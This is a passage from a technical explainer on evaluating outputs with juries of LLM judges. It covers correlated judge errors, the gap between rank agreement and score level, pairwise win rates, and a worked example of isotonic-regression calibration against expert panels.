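Ignoring the overlap between judges' opinions can make a comparison between two systems look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of answers and tested whether their ten small judges significantly preferred one set to the other. In the category with the largest discrepancy, counting all 1,000 votes as separate observations gave a significant result in 79% of draws, compared with 52% when each pair was counted once. In two other categories, the counting method changed the conclusion in at most 2% of draws.

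In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 models from ten providers on Kohli's three sentence datasets. By the same formula, the 32 models were worth 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes, no more than Kohli's nine models were.

The study also measured how well the jury reproduced disagreement among people. If 60 people out of 100 choose one label, 30 a second and 10 a third, a good jury's votes should split similarly. Estimating that split from m randomly drawn human labels gives an expected squared error of J/m, where J depends on how divided people are. Dividing J by the jury's squared error therefore gives the number of human labels that would do equally well. The 32 models did as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 human labels on the three datasets. Adding an unlimited number of models that resembled these on average would raise those figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

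The choice of judges mattered more than adding to the 32 models. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two with others ranked 15th or lower. The best swaps made the judges' errors less alike and raised the accuracy of the majority vote by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The researchers chose and tested these juries on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new items.

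Adding a different kind of evidence to a jury can help more than adding another model. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven judges decide whether programs were correct, then replaced one judge's vote with the result of running about a fifth of each program's tests. The effective number of votes barely changed, but accuracy rose. Replacing one vote can change the verdict only when the jury splits 4–3, which happened on 16% of the programs. On those programs, replacing a randomly chosen vote raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on average.

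Replacing a vote on the majority side of each 4–3 split worked even better, raising overall accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%. The partial tests alone were right 87.6% of the time, so in this case they were more accurate than the jury they supplemented.

### Unanimous and wrong

To save expert time, graders often send experts only the outputs on which jurors disagree. This misses shared errors, because jurors that make the same mistake agree. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, measured the problem with three small open-weight models that judged short factual claims from memory. They made false claims by changing a number or a name in true ones.

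They then kept only the false claims that GPT-4o, a stronger model, could recognise as false. The three jurors unanimously accepted 15.9% of those with a changed number, about 3 times the rate that independent errors would produce. The jurors unanimously accepted only 3.1% of those with a changed name, but that was 18 times the rate that independent errors would produce.

When the same jurors received a trusted reference text with each claim, they never unanimously accepted a false claim of either kind. The references directly contradicted the altered details, which made the task easy. A harder test used 190 false scientific claims, with published abstracts as the references. The jurors unanimously accepted 10 of these claims without the abstracts and none with them, although their errors were still somewhat correlated.

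Zhou and Lin also compared rules for deciding which claims to check against a reference. Without any checks, the majority accepted 43% of the claims with a changed number. Checking only the claims on which jurors disagreed reduced this to 20%, and checking every claim that the majority accepted reduced it to zero.

References do not correct every kind of error. The majority accepted about 1% of self-contradictory false claims when jurors had no reference and 14% when they had one, perhaps because they compared the claim with the reference and overlooked the contradiction. The VALID jurors also had references and were still too strict.

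### Random error and shared error

For graded scores, a juror's error is the expert panel's score minus the juror's score. It can be split into three parts: an offset b that all jurors share on every output, an error s that they share on a particular output, and an error r that belongs to one juror. If s and r average zero and are unrelated, and the jurors' own errors are independent of one another, the mean score of k jurors has a mean squared error of

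b² + Var(s) + Var(r)/k.

Only the last term shrinks as the jury grows. Suppose all the jurors are one point too strict, Var(s) is 0.2 and Var(r) is 0.3. The mean squared error is 1.5 for one juror, 1.3 for three and 1.23 for nine, and it never falls below 1.2.

The correlation between two jurors' errors in this example is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3), or 0.4. It would be the same without the offset, because adding a constant to every score does not change a correlation. The effective number of votes therefore cannot show whether a whole jury is too strict.

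A large jury with a shared bias can also be misleadingly precise. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives the example of twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their judgments reduces random noise to 0.29 of one evaluator's, but it reduces bias only as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would. If such a jury graded the same outputs again, its scores would hardly change, but they would be almost as biased as one evaluator's.

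Estimates for graded scores are less settled than those for verdicts. Acharya and colleagues report mean correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between judges, which would limit a jury to between 2.0 and 1.4 effective votes. These appear to be correlations between scores rather than errors. Accurate judges' scores are correlated because they all reflect the quality of the output, so the true limits may be higher.

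Expert scores on a sample of outputs make it possible to correct the offset and any part of s that varies with the jury's score, but not a shared mistake that can't be detected from the jury's scores. If every juror gives a dangerous output the same score as a safe one, any correction based on those scores will treat the two alike.

### When a weak juror is worth keeping

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) argues against discarding weak jurors when human labels are available. A juror that is right on 30% of yes-or-no questions is as informative as one that is right on 70%, because reversing its verdicts makes it right on 70%. Only a juror that is right exactly half the time adds no information. An extra juror cannot worsen the best possible prediction from all the verdicts, because its verdicts can be ignored. This argument assumes that the jurors' reliability is known, but in practice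 researchers must estimate it from a limited number of labels.

Li tested the idea on four sets of paired answers with 38 to 174 judges each, using half of each set to fit the method and half to test it. Before calibration, small juries did better. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs, the best three judges were right 80% of the time, while a weighted vote of all 38 was right 74% of the time. Li then calibrated the combined probabilities, so that stated confidence would better match accuracy, and measured their log loss, which is high when a method gives the right answer a low probability. After calibration, the full jury had a lower loss than the best three or five judges on every benchmark, and a lower loss than the best ten on three of the four.

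The losses are hard to believe. On JudgeBench, the calibrated loss for all 38 judges was 0.016, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 98% for the right answer. Rescaling the probabilities from a vote that is right 74% of the time should not produce a loss nearly that low. The theoretical argument still holds without these figures, but the measured advantage of large juries needs replication.

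*VoirDire* (2026) provides some independent support. Its calibrated method improved on 11 of 12 datasets when the jury grew from two judges to the full set of 11 for graded scores or 20 for other tasks. On the twelfth, the mean absolute error rose from 1.60 to 1.86. Because the comparison starts from only two judges, it does not show that a jury of 20 is better than a well-chosen jury of five.

Weak jurors are useful only if the method for combining scores learns how to treat each juror separately. A plain mean gives the worst juror as much weight as the best, which probably explains why adding weak jurors made the mean less accurate in *Who Judges the Judge?*.

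### How labels limit the size of a jury

Methods that combine jurors more flexibly need more human labels. The most flexible is a joint table, which stores the average human label for every possible combination of verdicts. It can capture, for example, that juror 2 is reliable only when juror 5 disagrees. But seven jurors that answer yes or no can produce 128 combinations, and seven that score from 1 to 5 can produce 78,125. A few hundred labelled outputs would leave nearly all of the larger table empty.

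*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared joint tables with simpler methods such as means, weighted votes and regressions, using seven judges, four benchmarks and 20 to 800 labels for fitting. The simpler methods had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and in 11 the difference was statistically clear.

The researchers also used a separate set of labels to choose how many of the seven judges each table should use. On news summaries, the tables used an average of 1.5 judges when fitted on 32 labels and 2.5 when fitted on 800. On pairs of answers to instructions, they used an average of 2.4 with 20 labels and 4.1 with 300. More labels made larger juries worthwhile, but even the largest samples did not justify a table for all seven judges.

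A joint table does better when the right answer depends on the combination of verdicts and the sample is large enough to include that combination. In artificial data where the answer depended on the combination of six judges' verdicts, the table's mean squared error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 once there were enough labels to cover every combination.

The labels must be divided among choosing the jurors, fitting, and comparing the finished methods. Zhu and colleagues suggest a split of about 1:2:1, which would leave about 200 of 400 expert-scored outputs for fitting.

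One of the simpler methods in the comparison averages the jurors' scores and fits a single isotonic curve to the average. Because the curve has only one input, adding jurors does not make it harder to fit. But the method ignores how much the jurors disagreed. An output scored 3, 3 and 3 gets the same calibrated score as one scored 1, 3 and 5, because both have a mean of 3.

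## Agreement on order and agreement on level

A jury's scores can match an expert panel's in two ways. *Order agreement* is how similarly two graders rank the same outputs, and *level agreement* is how closely their numerical scores match. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) illustrates the difference with a worker with paralegal experience and an LLM judge. Both score five AI-written case summaries on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more means usable without edits. The worker gives the summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and the judge gives them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their rankings are identical, so Spearman's ρ is 1, but the worker accepts three summaries and the judge accepts none.

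### Why a correlation cannot reveal the level

The judge's scores in this example are the worker's scores minus 4. More generally, suppose every score x becomes ax + b, where a is positive. The number b shifts the scale, and a stretches or squeezes it. If one output scored x₁ and another x₂, the difference between their new scores is

(ax₁ + b) − (ax₂ + b) = a(x₁ − x₂),

which has the same sign as before. Every pair of outputs keeps its order, so ρ doesn't change, and neither does the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. But the mean can change to anything. To give the new scores a mean of m, set b = m − ax̄, where x̄ is the old mean. Apart from the limits at the ends of the scale, a perfect rank correlation is therefore compatible with any average score.

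A judge can rank answers in the same order as experts but reverse a comparison of two models, because its scores are spaced differently. For example, if experts score model A's two answers 3 and 3, and model B's 1 and 4, A has the higher mean (3 against 2.5). A judge that scores A's answers 2 and 2, and B's 1 and 5, ranks the four answers in the same order but gives B the higher mean (3 against 2).

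Correlations have the same weakness with yes-or-no verdicts. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) points out that the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations are always equal on such data, so reporting all three adds no evidence. Cohen's kappa equals the correlation when the judge gives yes verdicts as often as the human, and is closer to zero otherwise. Suppose experts pass 60 of 100 outputs and a judge passes only 20, all of them among the experts' 60. The correlation is 0.41 and kappa is 0.29. Kappa reflects some of the difference in level but not its direction, since it would be the same if the judge had passed 60 and the experts 20. Reporting the two pass rates shows the direction.

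A grader can also fail in the opposite way, matching the distribution of human marks but putting the answers in the wrong order, as *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) notes.

### An audit against workers' ratings

To see how often graders agree on order or level but not both, Lyu and Thompson used an existing survey in which people in the United States rated AI responses to workplace tasks from occupations in which they reported experience. They rated how a manager would view each response on a nine-point scale, from 1 (start again from scratch) through 7 (just good enough without edits) to 9 (superior without edits).

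The researchers compared 4,501 of these ratings with the scores of 33 judge configurations, each a model or group of models with a particular prompt and settings. They measured order agreement on pairs of responses to the same task that the workers had scored differently. A judge received 1 point for putting a pair in the workers' order, half a point for a tie and 0 for the reverse order, so guessing would average 0.5. Bias is the judge's mean score minus the workers' mean, so its sign is the opposite of the offset's.

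| Grader | Order accuracy | Bias | Responses scored 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | – | 0 | 61.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.595 | −3.23 | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, one response at a time | 0.545 | +0.12 | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.507 | +0.91 | 97.9% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen, one response at a time | 0.596 | +1.21 | 89.8% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen, all responses to a task together | 0.658 | −0.65 | 51.0% |
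| Four juries (medians) | 0.643 | −1.31 | 35.3% |
| Word-based regression | 0.643 | −0.05 | 43.5% |

All 33 configurations ordered responses better than chance, and 25 reached at least 0.60. The best reached 0.658, but a simple regression on the words in each response, with no language model, reached 0.643. The regression had an advantage over most of the judges because it learned from 36,649 other ratings in the same survey, while they saw a few examples or none. Still, its result suggests that much of the agreement on order could come from surface features of the text.

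On average, 29 of the 33 configurations scored responses lower than the workers did and the other four scored them higher, with a median bias of −1.18 points. The share of responses judged acceptable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9% across configurations, so an estimate of how much work AI can do would depend heavily on which judge was used. Most of the sampled responses were acceptable in 68.7% of 307 occupations by the workers' scores, but in only one occupation by Opus's.

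A grader with a small average bias can still accept the wrong share of responses. GPT-OSS was only 0.12 points too lenient, but its scores clustered near the pass mark, and it accepted 17 percentage points more responses than the workers did. A program that gives every response the average score from the training data, 6.92, has a bias of only −0.05, but it accepts nothing because the pass mark is 7.

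Only one worker rated each response, so a disagreement about a particular response could be the worker's error. But random errors would largely cancel over thousands of ratings, and could not explain a bias of one or more points. The 33 judge configurations were also less varied than 33 different models would be, because many were versions of the same Qwen model.

### Juries and shared strictness

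The audit included four juries of three judges each. Their median order accuracy was 0.643, slightly above the 0.631 for all configurations, but their median bias was −1.31 points. Configurations that sampled the same model five times and combined its scores had a median bias of −1.53. These groups used different models and prompts, so the figures don't isolate the effect of combining scores. Averaging lets strict and lenient jurors offset one another, but most judges in this audit were strict, and choosing a jury whose biases cancel requires human scores.

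Essay grading shows the same pattern. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored 977 practice essays for a Brazilian national exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Each model's scores had a correlation of between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human scores, but the models' mean scores differed by up to 219 points. The most lenient, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 below.

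Eleven of the models also scored four sets of English school essays that two trained raters had marked. All 11 were stricter than the raters on every set. The raters' means differed by at most 1% of the score range, while a jury that averaged all 11 models would have scored the essays too low by about 19% of the range, or nearly 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

Statistical models that correct for judges' strictness still need human scores to solve this problem. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends the many-facet Rasch model, in which the chance of a high score depends on the tested model's ability minus the item's difficulty and the judge's strictness. This prevents a tested model from ranking higher just because it had a lenient judge. But adding the same amount to every tested model's ability and every judge's strictness leaves the predicted scores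 unchanged. The judges' scores can therefore show which judges are stricter than others, but not whether all of them are too strict.

### Choosing a judge by how well it ranks

Researchers often choose the judge whose rankings best match people's. In Lyu and Thompson's audit, a judge's ranking accuracy was a poor guide to the level of its scores. Opus and the fine-tuned Qwen that scored one response at a time had almost the same ranking accuracy, but their mean scores differed by 4.4 points.

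Lyu and Thompson estimated how much error results from choosing a configuration on order accuracy alone. They split the tasks in half at random 1,000 times, chose a configuration on one half and tested it on the other. Choosing the configuration with the highest order accuracy gave an average error of 10.5 percentage points in the share of acceptable responses. Choosing the one with the smallest error in that share reduced the average error to 5.8 points and lowered order accuracy by only 0.018. Choosing the one with the smallest average bias gave the largest error, 17.3 points, because it selected GPT-OSS every time.

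A change that improves ranking can make average scores less informative. When the fine-tuned Qwen scored all the responses to a task together, with worked examples, its order accuracy rose from 0.596 to 0.658, but the correlation between its average score for each task and the workers' average fell from 0.215 to 0.096. This is probably because the model scored each response relative to the others in its group, so the best response in a weak group scored about as high as the best in a strong one. Both changes appeared again on a separate set of tasks, but the drop in task-level correlation was clear only in this fine-tuned model.

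A judge's scores can correlate well with reference scores overall but rank the answers within each task poorly. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score several answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all the answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 was better at recognising which prompts had received poor answers than at picking the best answer to a given prompt.

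### The case for using judges only to compare

One response to unreliable levels is to stop using them. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) recommends treating LLM judges mainly as comparators and reporting a *win rate*, the share of prompts on which model A's answer beats model B's, with ties counting as half. A win rate stays the same if a judge's scale is shifted, stretched or unevenly spaced. In the invented example with two models, comparing their first answers and then their second answers gives A one win and one loss by either grader's scores, although the graders' mean scores favour different models.

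Sood's evidence comes from a reanalysis of 480 responses in a public dataset. The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, and the reference scores came from GPT-5 rather than from people. The judge gave 61% of the responses exactly 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its scores had a correlation of 0.39 with GPT-5's. When the judge scored two responses differently, GPT-5's scores put them in the same order 73.6% of the time. Counting each tie as half an agreement reduces that to 64%.

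For answers to the same prompt, the agreement was 84.6%, but there were only 26 such pairs. The judge was right on all 18 pairs in which one answer came from a system labelled "unhelpful", but on only four of the other eight. These comparisons also come from subtracting the judge's scores, so they add no information to the scores.

Landesberg provides stronger evidence by having GPT-5 compare answers directly as well as score them separately. On 7,000 pairs, the scores tied 59.8% of the time and the direct comparisons tied 3.9% of the time. Choosing answers by score achieved 21.1% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have achieved, while choosing by direct comparison achieved 61.2%. The pairs included 500 easy ones, which raised both of these shares. When the scores tied but the reference favoured one answer, the direct comparisons were right 78.5% of the time,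 so GPT-5 could often detect differences that its scores did not show.

*SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, cites a study in which GPT-5.4 matched attorneys' rankings better when it compared pairs of answers than when it scored them against a rubric. *SoK* nevertheless concludes that pairwise comparison, as currently used, suits leaderboards better than exams.

Comparisons also have weaknesses. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that irrelevant features a judge favours influence comparisons more than separate scores. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of similarly good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict for that pair. The models kept picking winners even though their separate scores for the two sets of answers differed by an average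 of only 0.2 to 0.4 points out of 10. A win therefore does not show that the difference is large enough to matter.

Comparisons do not always produce a better ranking than scores. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o mini assess the abstracts of 232 conference submissions. Its scores from 1 to 10 had a rank correlation of 0.422 with the human reviewers' scores, compared with 0.410 for Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses in comparisons.

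The direct scores were more than two points too high on average, and with a pass mark of 6 they rejected only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6. The Elo ratings rejected 66.4% of those papers. However, Huang and Zhou had rescaled the ratings so that the lowest-rated paper got 1 and the highest-rated got 10. This procedure would give the lowest-rated paper a 1 even if every paper were excellent, so the higher rejection rate does not show that comparisons found the right level.

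Huang and Zhou then tested both methods on all 11,513 scored submissions, with each pass mark set to reject the same share of papers as the reviewers had. Direct scoring now agreed slightly better with the reviewers than Elo did, though neither kappa was high (0.112 against 0.079). It also needed about a quarter as many model calls. Setting the pass marks this way required the reviewers' rejection rate, so the information about level came from people.

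### Questions that need a level

In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that one output is preferred to another depends only on the difference in their quality, so adding 10 to every output's quality leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Comparing the outputs with each other, however many times, therefore cannot show whether the best one is good enough to use.

A fixed point of comparison helps only if people know how good it is. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) studies a common method in which a judge compares every system's answers with those of one "anchor" system. How impressive a 70% win rate is depends on whether experts consider the anchor's answers good or dangerous.

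| Question | Are comparisons enough? | What else is needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these two answers is better? | Yes | – |
| How often does model A beat model B? | Yes | – |
| Which model has the higher mean score? | Not always | The spacing of the experts' scores |
| How many points better is model A? | No | The spacing of the experts' scores |
| What share of outputs is acceptable? | No | The experts' pass mark |
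| Is the best model safe enough to use? | No | The experts' standard of safety |

Sood accepts this limit and names safety thresholds, absolute guarantees and cost-benefit calculations as uses for which win rates are not enough.

Raw scores can be used to rank outputs if the same jury grades them all and experts have confirmed that it ranks such outputs well. They can also show how many points apart two models are if the jury's offset is the same for both. Suppose a jury gives two models means of 3.2 and 2.8. If it is one point too strict with both, the experts' means would be 4.2 and 3.8, and the gap would still be 0.4. If it is one point too strict with the first and half a point too strict with the second, the experts' means would be 4.2 and 3.3, and the gap would be 0.9, more than twice what the jury's scores show.

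Comparing raw scores from different juries is riskier. Sunkavalli found that replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 as a judge lowered the mean score of the same essays by 133 points out of 1,000. Anyone who made that change between grading two classes would have seen a large drop in scores even if both classes wrote equally well.

Raw scores alone cannot establish how many outputs pass or fail. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the Brazilian essays passed on their human scores but failed on the scores from Amazon's Nova Lite, the strictest of the cheaper judges. Subtracting the average bias would correct the mean, but a judge can be stricter at one end of the scale than at the other. The judges were stricter with better essays on two of Sunkavalli's four sets of English essays, showed no such pattern on a third, and were stricter with weaker essays on the fourth. Where strictness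 varies like this, the correction has to depend on the score, so it must be a curve rather than a single number.

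## Isotonic regression step by step

Isotonic regression is one way to estimate such a curve. It needs a calibration sample, which is a set of outputs that both the jury and the expert panel have scored. Its only assumption about the curve's shape is that a higher raw score never gets a lower calibrated score. Among the curves that meet this condition, it picks the one closest to the panel's scores.

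### The least-squares problem

Let xᵢ be a juror's score for output i, and yᵢ the panel's score for the same output. Isotonic regression finds the function f that minimises

Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))², subject to f(a) ≤ f(b) whenever a < b.

The sum adds the squared differences between the panel's scores and the calibrated scores. Ordinary linear regression minimises the same sum but requires f to be a straight line. Isotonic regression lets f rise steeply in one place and stay flat in another, as long as it never falls.

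Ayer, Brunk and colleagues (1955) described the method in *An Empirical Distribution Function for Sampling with Incomplete Information*. They considered a series of experiments in which the true chance of success never rises from one experiment to the next, although the observed success rates sometimes do. They merged neighbouring experiments whose rates were in the wrong order until no such pair was left. They noted that an investigator might well do this by intuition, and showed that it gives the maximum-likelihood estimates, the probabilities that make the observed results most likely. A 1972 book by Barlow, Bartholomew, Bremner and Brunk, *Statistical Inference Under Order Restrictions*, set out the wider theory.

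Berta, Bach and Jordan (2024), in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression*, credit Zadrozny and Elkan with adapting the method in 2002 to correct classifiers. For a spam filter, y is 1 for spam and 0 for anything else, and the fitted curve corrects the filter's probabilities. For a juror, y is the panel's score from 1 to 5, so f(x) estimates the panel's average score for outputs the juror scored x.

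### Pooling scores that are out of order

In this invented calibration sample, a juror and a panel have scored the same 18 outputs.

| Juror's score | Panel's scores | Number of outputs | Panel's mean | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 4, 4, 4 | 5 | 3.2 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 4, 5 | 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

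The panel's mean falls from 3.5 to 3.2 between juror scores 2 and 3, so the five means cannot serve as the curve. The *pool-adjacent-violators algorithm* repairs them as follows:

1. Group the outputs by the juror's score and calculate the panel's mean for each group.
2. Find two neighbouring groups whose means are in the wrong order. Here they are the groups with juror scores 2 and 3.
3. Merge them and calculate the mean of all their outputs. The panel's scores add up to 14 in one group and 16 in the other, so the new mean is 30/9, or 3.33.
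4. Check the order again, and stop when no mean is lower than the one before it. The means are now 2.5, 3.33, 4.4 and 4.5, so the algorithm stops.

The merged mean is 3.33 rather than 3.35, the midpoint of 3.5 and 3.2, because the group with the lower mean has one more output. Merging two groups can create a new violation. If the panel had scored the first two outputs 3 and 4, their mean would be 3.5, which is above 3.33. The algorithm would then merge all three groups, and juror scores 1, 2 and 3 would all become 37/11, or 3.36.

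To see why pooling gives the best curve, suppose the best curve had f(2) below f(3). If f(2) is below 3.5, raising it slightly brings it closer to its group's mean. If f(2) is 3.5 or more, then f(3) is above 3.5, and lowering f(3) slightly brings it closer to its group's mean of 3.2. Either change reduces the error without breaking the order, so the curve was not the best one. The two values must therefore be equal, and the single value that best fits the nine outputs is their mean.

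The constraint adds very little error in this example. The juror's raw scores have a sum of squared errors of 25. The five unconstrained means would reduce it to 10.0, and the isotonic curve reduces it to 10.2.

### What calibration does to the scores

Each calibrated score is the mean of the panel's scores for the outputs that receive it. Replacing scores with their mean doesn't change their total, so the 18 calibrated scores add up to 66, as the panel's do. Both sets have a mean of 3.67, compared with 3.06 for the juror's original scores. On the calibration sample, isotonic regression always reduces the offset to zero.

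A zero offset is therefore weak evidence that a calibration is useful. Giving every output a score of 3.67 would also produce a zero offset, without any juror. Lyu and Thompson found the same thing in their audit of workplace tasks. They divided the tasks into five parts and tested isotonic curves on each part after fitting them on the other four. The average bias fell to at most 0.003 points for every judge configuration with nearly complete scores, but a constant fitted in the same way, which ignored the judge, did about as well.

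Calibration also creates ties. The outputs that the juror scored 2 or 3 now all have a score of 3.33. A never-decreasing curve cannot reverse the order of two outputs, but it can give them the same score. *Probability calibration*, a guide for users of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns that ranking measures may change for this reason. In VALID, each juror's rank correlation with the panels was 0.04 to 0.08 lower after calibration, though Rouillard and colleagues found none of these changes statistically significant.

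Third, calibration narrows the range of scores. The panel used the whole scale from 1 to 5, but the calibrated scores run only from 2.5 to 4.5. The panel's scores have a variance of 1.00, of which 0.43 is variance among the calibrated scores and 0.57 is variation among outputs that share a calibrated score. For instance, the output that the panel rated 1 has a calibrated score of 3.33, because the juror gave it the same score as three outputs that the panel rated 4. Because calibrated scores are averages, they are a poor basis for counting very bad outputs.

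The more weakly a juror's scores are related to the panel's, the narrower the range of the calibrated scores. In one of Lyu and Thompson's analyses, the judges' scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in the workers' ratings. Calibrating such scores with a straight line would give them a standard deviation at most 29% of the ratings', so most calibrated scores would be close to the average rating.

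Isotonic regression also fits no value for raw scores missing from the calibration sample. If the juror had not given any of the 18 outputs a 5, software would typically reuse the value for 4. For scores between two observed ones, Rouillard and colleagues draw straight lines between the whole-number scores, so 3.5 in the example would become 3.87, halfway between 3.33 and 4.4.

### How two models can change places

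Calibration keeps individual outputs in the same order, apart from ties, but it can change which of two models has the higher average because it changes the spacing of the scores. Suppose the juror gives both of model A's outputs a 3, and gives model B's outputs a 1 and a 4. Model A has the higher average, 3 against 2.5, but model B will have the higher average after calibration if the gap between the calibrated scores for 3 and 4 is larger than the gap between those for 1 and 3.

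| Model | Raw scores | Raw mean | Calibrated scores | Calibrated mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3.33, 3.33 | 3.33 |
| B | 1, 4 | 2.5 | 2.5, 4.4 | 3.45 |

A is half a point ahead of B before calibration and 0.12 points behind after it. On the raw scale, B's 1 is two points below A's 3, and B's 4 is one point above it. On the panel's scale, those gaps become 0.83 and 1.07 points.

A model's calibrated mean depends on how high each step of the curve is and on how many of the model's outputs reach it:

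calibrated mean = f(1) + Σ [f(k) − f(k − 1)] × (share of outputs scored k or higher), for k from 2 to 5.

The raw mean follows the same formula with f(1) = 1 and every step equal to 1. In the example, the calibrated steps to scores 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 0.83, 0, 1.07 and 0.10. All of A's outputs reach 3 and none reach 4, and half of B's reach 4. A therefore has an advantage at scores 2 and 3, but calibration removes the one at 3 because that step is 0.

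The formula also shows that A's mean cannot fall below B's under any never-decreasing curve if, at every score, A's share of outputs at or above that score is at least as large as B's. A reversal therefore requires A to have the larger share at some scores and B at others, as can happen when one model is consistently mediocre and the other is sometimes excellent and sometimes bad.

A reversal can be correct. If the curve accurately maps the juror's scores to the panel's, the panel would prefer B's outputs on average, and the order of the raw means was wrong. But the new order is only as reliable as the curve, and a lead of 0.12 points is not reliable when the curve was fitted on 18 outputs.

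### Calibrating each juror or the whole jury

Researchers can calibrate a jury's scores by fitting a curve for each juror and averaging the calibrated scores, or by averaging the raw scores and fitting a single curve to the result. Rouillard and colleagues used the first method for VALID, which required 12 curves because there were three jurors and four scores per diagnosis.

The choice can affect the order of outputs. Suppose two jurors both have the curve from the example, and they score the first output 3 and 3 and the second 1 and 4. Calibrating each juror before averaging gives 3.33 for the first output and 3.45 for the second, so the second ranks higher. A curve fitted to the jury's average cannot rank the second output higher, because the raw averages are 3.0 and 2.5 and the curve never decreases. The guarantee that outputs keep their order therefore applies to a single juror or to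 a curve for the jury's average, but not to an average of separately calibrated jurors.

Calibrating each juror before averaging the scores removes differences in strictness, so the average does not jump upwards if a strict juror fails to return a score. It also leaves more outputs at each value, because each juror's curve has only five possible inputs, while the average of three whole-number scores can take 13.

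The disadvantage is that averaging separately calibrated scores can make the jury's scores too moderate. In the example, outputs that the juror scored 1 had a panel mean of 2.5. If a second juror with partly different errors also scores an output 1, that is further evidence that the output is bad, so the panel mean for such outputs is probably below 2.5. Averaging the two calibrated scores still gives 2.5. A curve fitted to the jury's average score could capture the lower value if the calibration sample has enough outputs that both jurors scored 1.

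In VALID, the choice made little difference. When Rouillard and colleagues calibrated the jury's average directly, they found no statistically significant change in offset, RMSE, rank correlation or weighted kappa. This may be partly because the three jurors agreed closely. The choice could matter more for a jury whose members differ widely in strictness.

### Simpler curves and matched distributions

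Isotonic regression is one of several ways to convert a juror's scores. The table shows five methods applied to the 18 outputs. The last column shows how well each method predicts the panel's score for an output when fitted on the other 17, with each output left out in turn.

| Method | Calibrated values for scores 1 to 5 | RMSE on the same outputs | RMSE on left-out outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
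| Panel's mean for every output | 3.67 throughout | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Constant shift | 1.61, 2.61, 3.61, 4.61, 5.61 | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| Straight line | 2.65, 3.14, 3.64, 4.13, 4.63 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Matched distributions | 1.5, 3.0, 4.0, 4.2, 5.0 | 0.97 | 1.06 |
| Isotonic regression | 2.5, 3.33, 3.33, 4.4, 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

**A constant shift** adds the offset, 0.61, to every score. A small sample is enough to estimate this one number, but the method assumes that the juror is equally strict at every score. It also turns a 5 into 5.61, which is off the scale. In this example, it does slightly worse than giving every output the panel's overall mean, because it keeps the juror's exaggerated gaps between scores.

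A straight line can also squeeze those gaps. The best line has a slope of 0.49, so a one-point difference between two of the juror's scores becomes about half a point on the panel's scale. The line needs only two numbers, a slope and an intercept. It cannot reverse the order of two models' averages, because each extra point from the juror adds the same amount to the calibrated score. It fits poorly when the juror is stricter at some quality levels than at others, for example when it scores bad outputs as the panel does but never gives good ones more than 4.

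Isotonic regression always fits the calibration sample at least as well as a rising straight line, because such a line is one of the curves it can fit. Its lower error on those outputs (0.75 against 0.81) therefore doesn't show that it is better. On left-out outputs, the line has the lower error (0.89 against 0.95), so eighteen outputs are too few to make the extra flexibility of isotonic regression worthwhile.

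Research on larger samples supports this. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares a straight-line correction with a neural network that can reshape the whole distribution of scores. With 100 human-scored outputs, the two had similar average errors per output, but the line reproduced the distribution of human scores better. With 1,500 outputs, the network was better on every measure. Both methods kept the overall mean within 0.08 points of the human mean at every sample size, so the mean was again the easiest to correct. The paper recommends starting with a line and moving to a flexible curve only when the line's remaining errors show a clear pattern.

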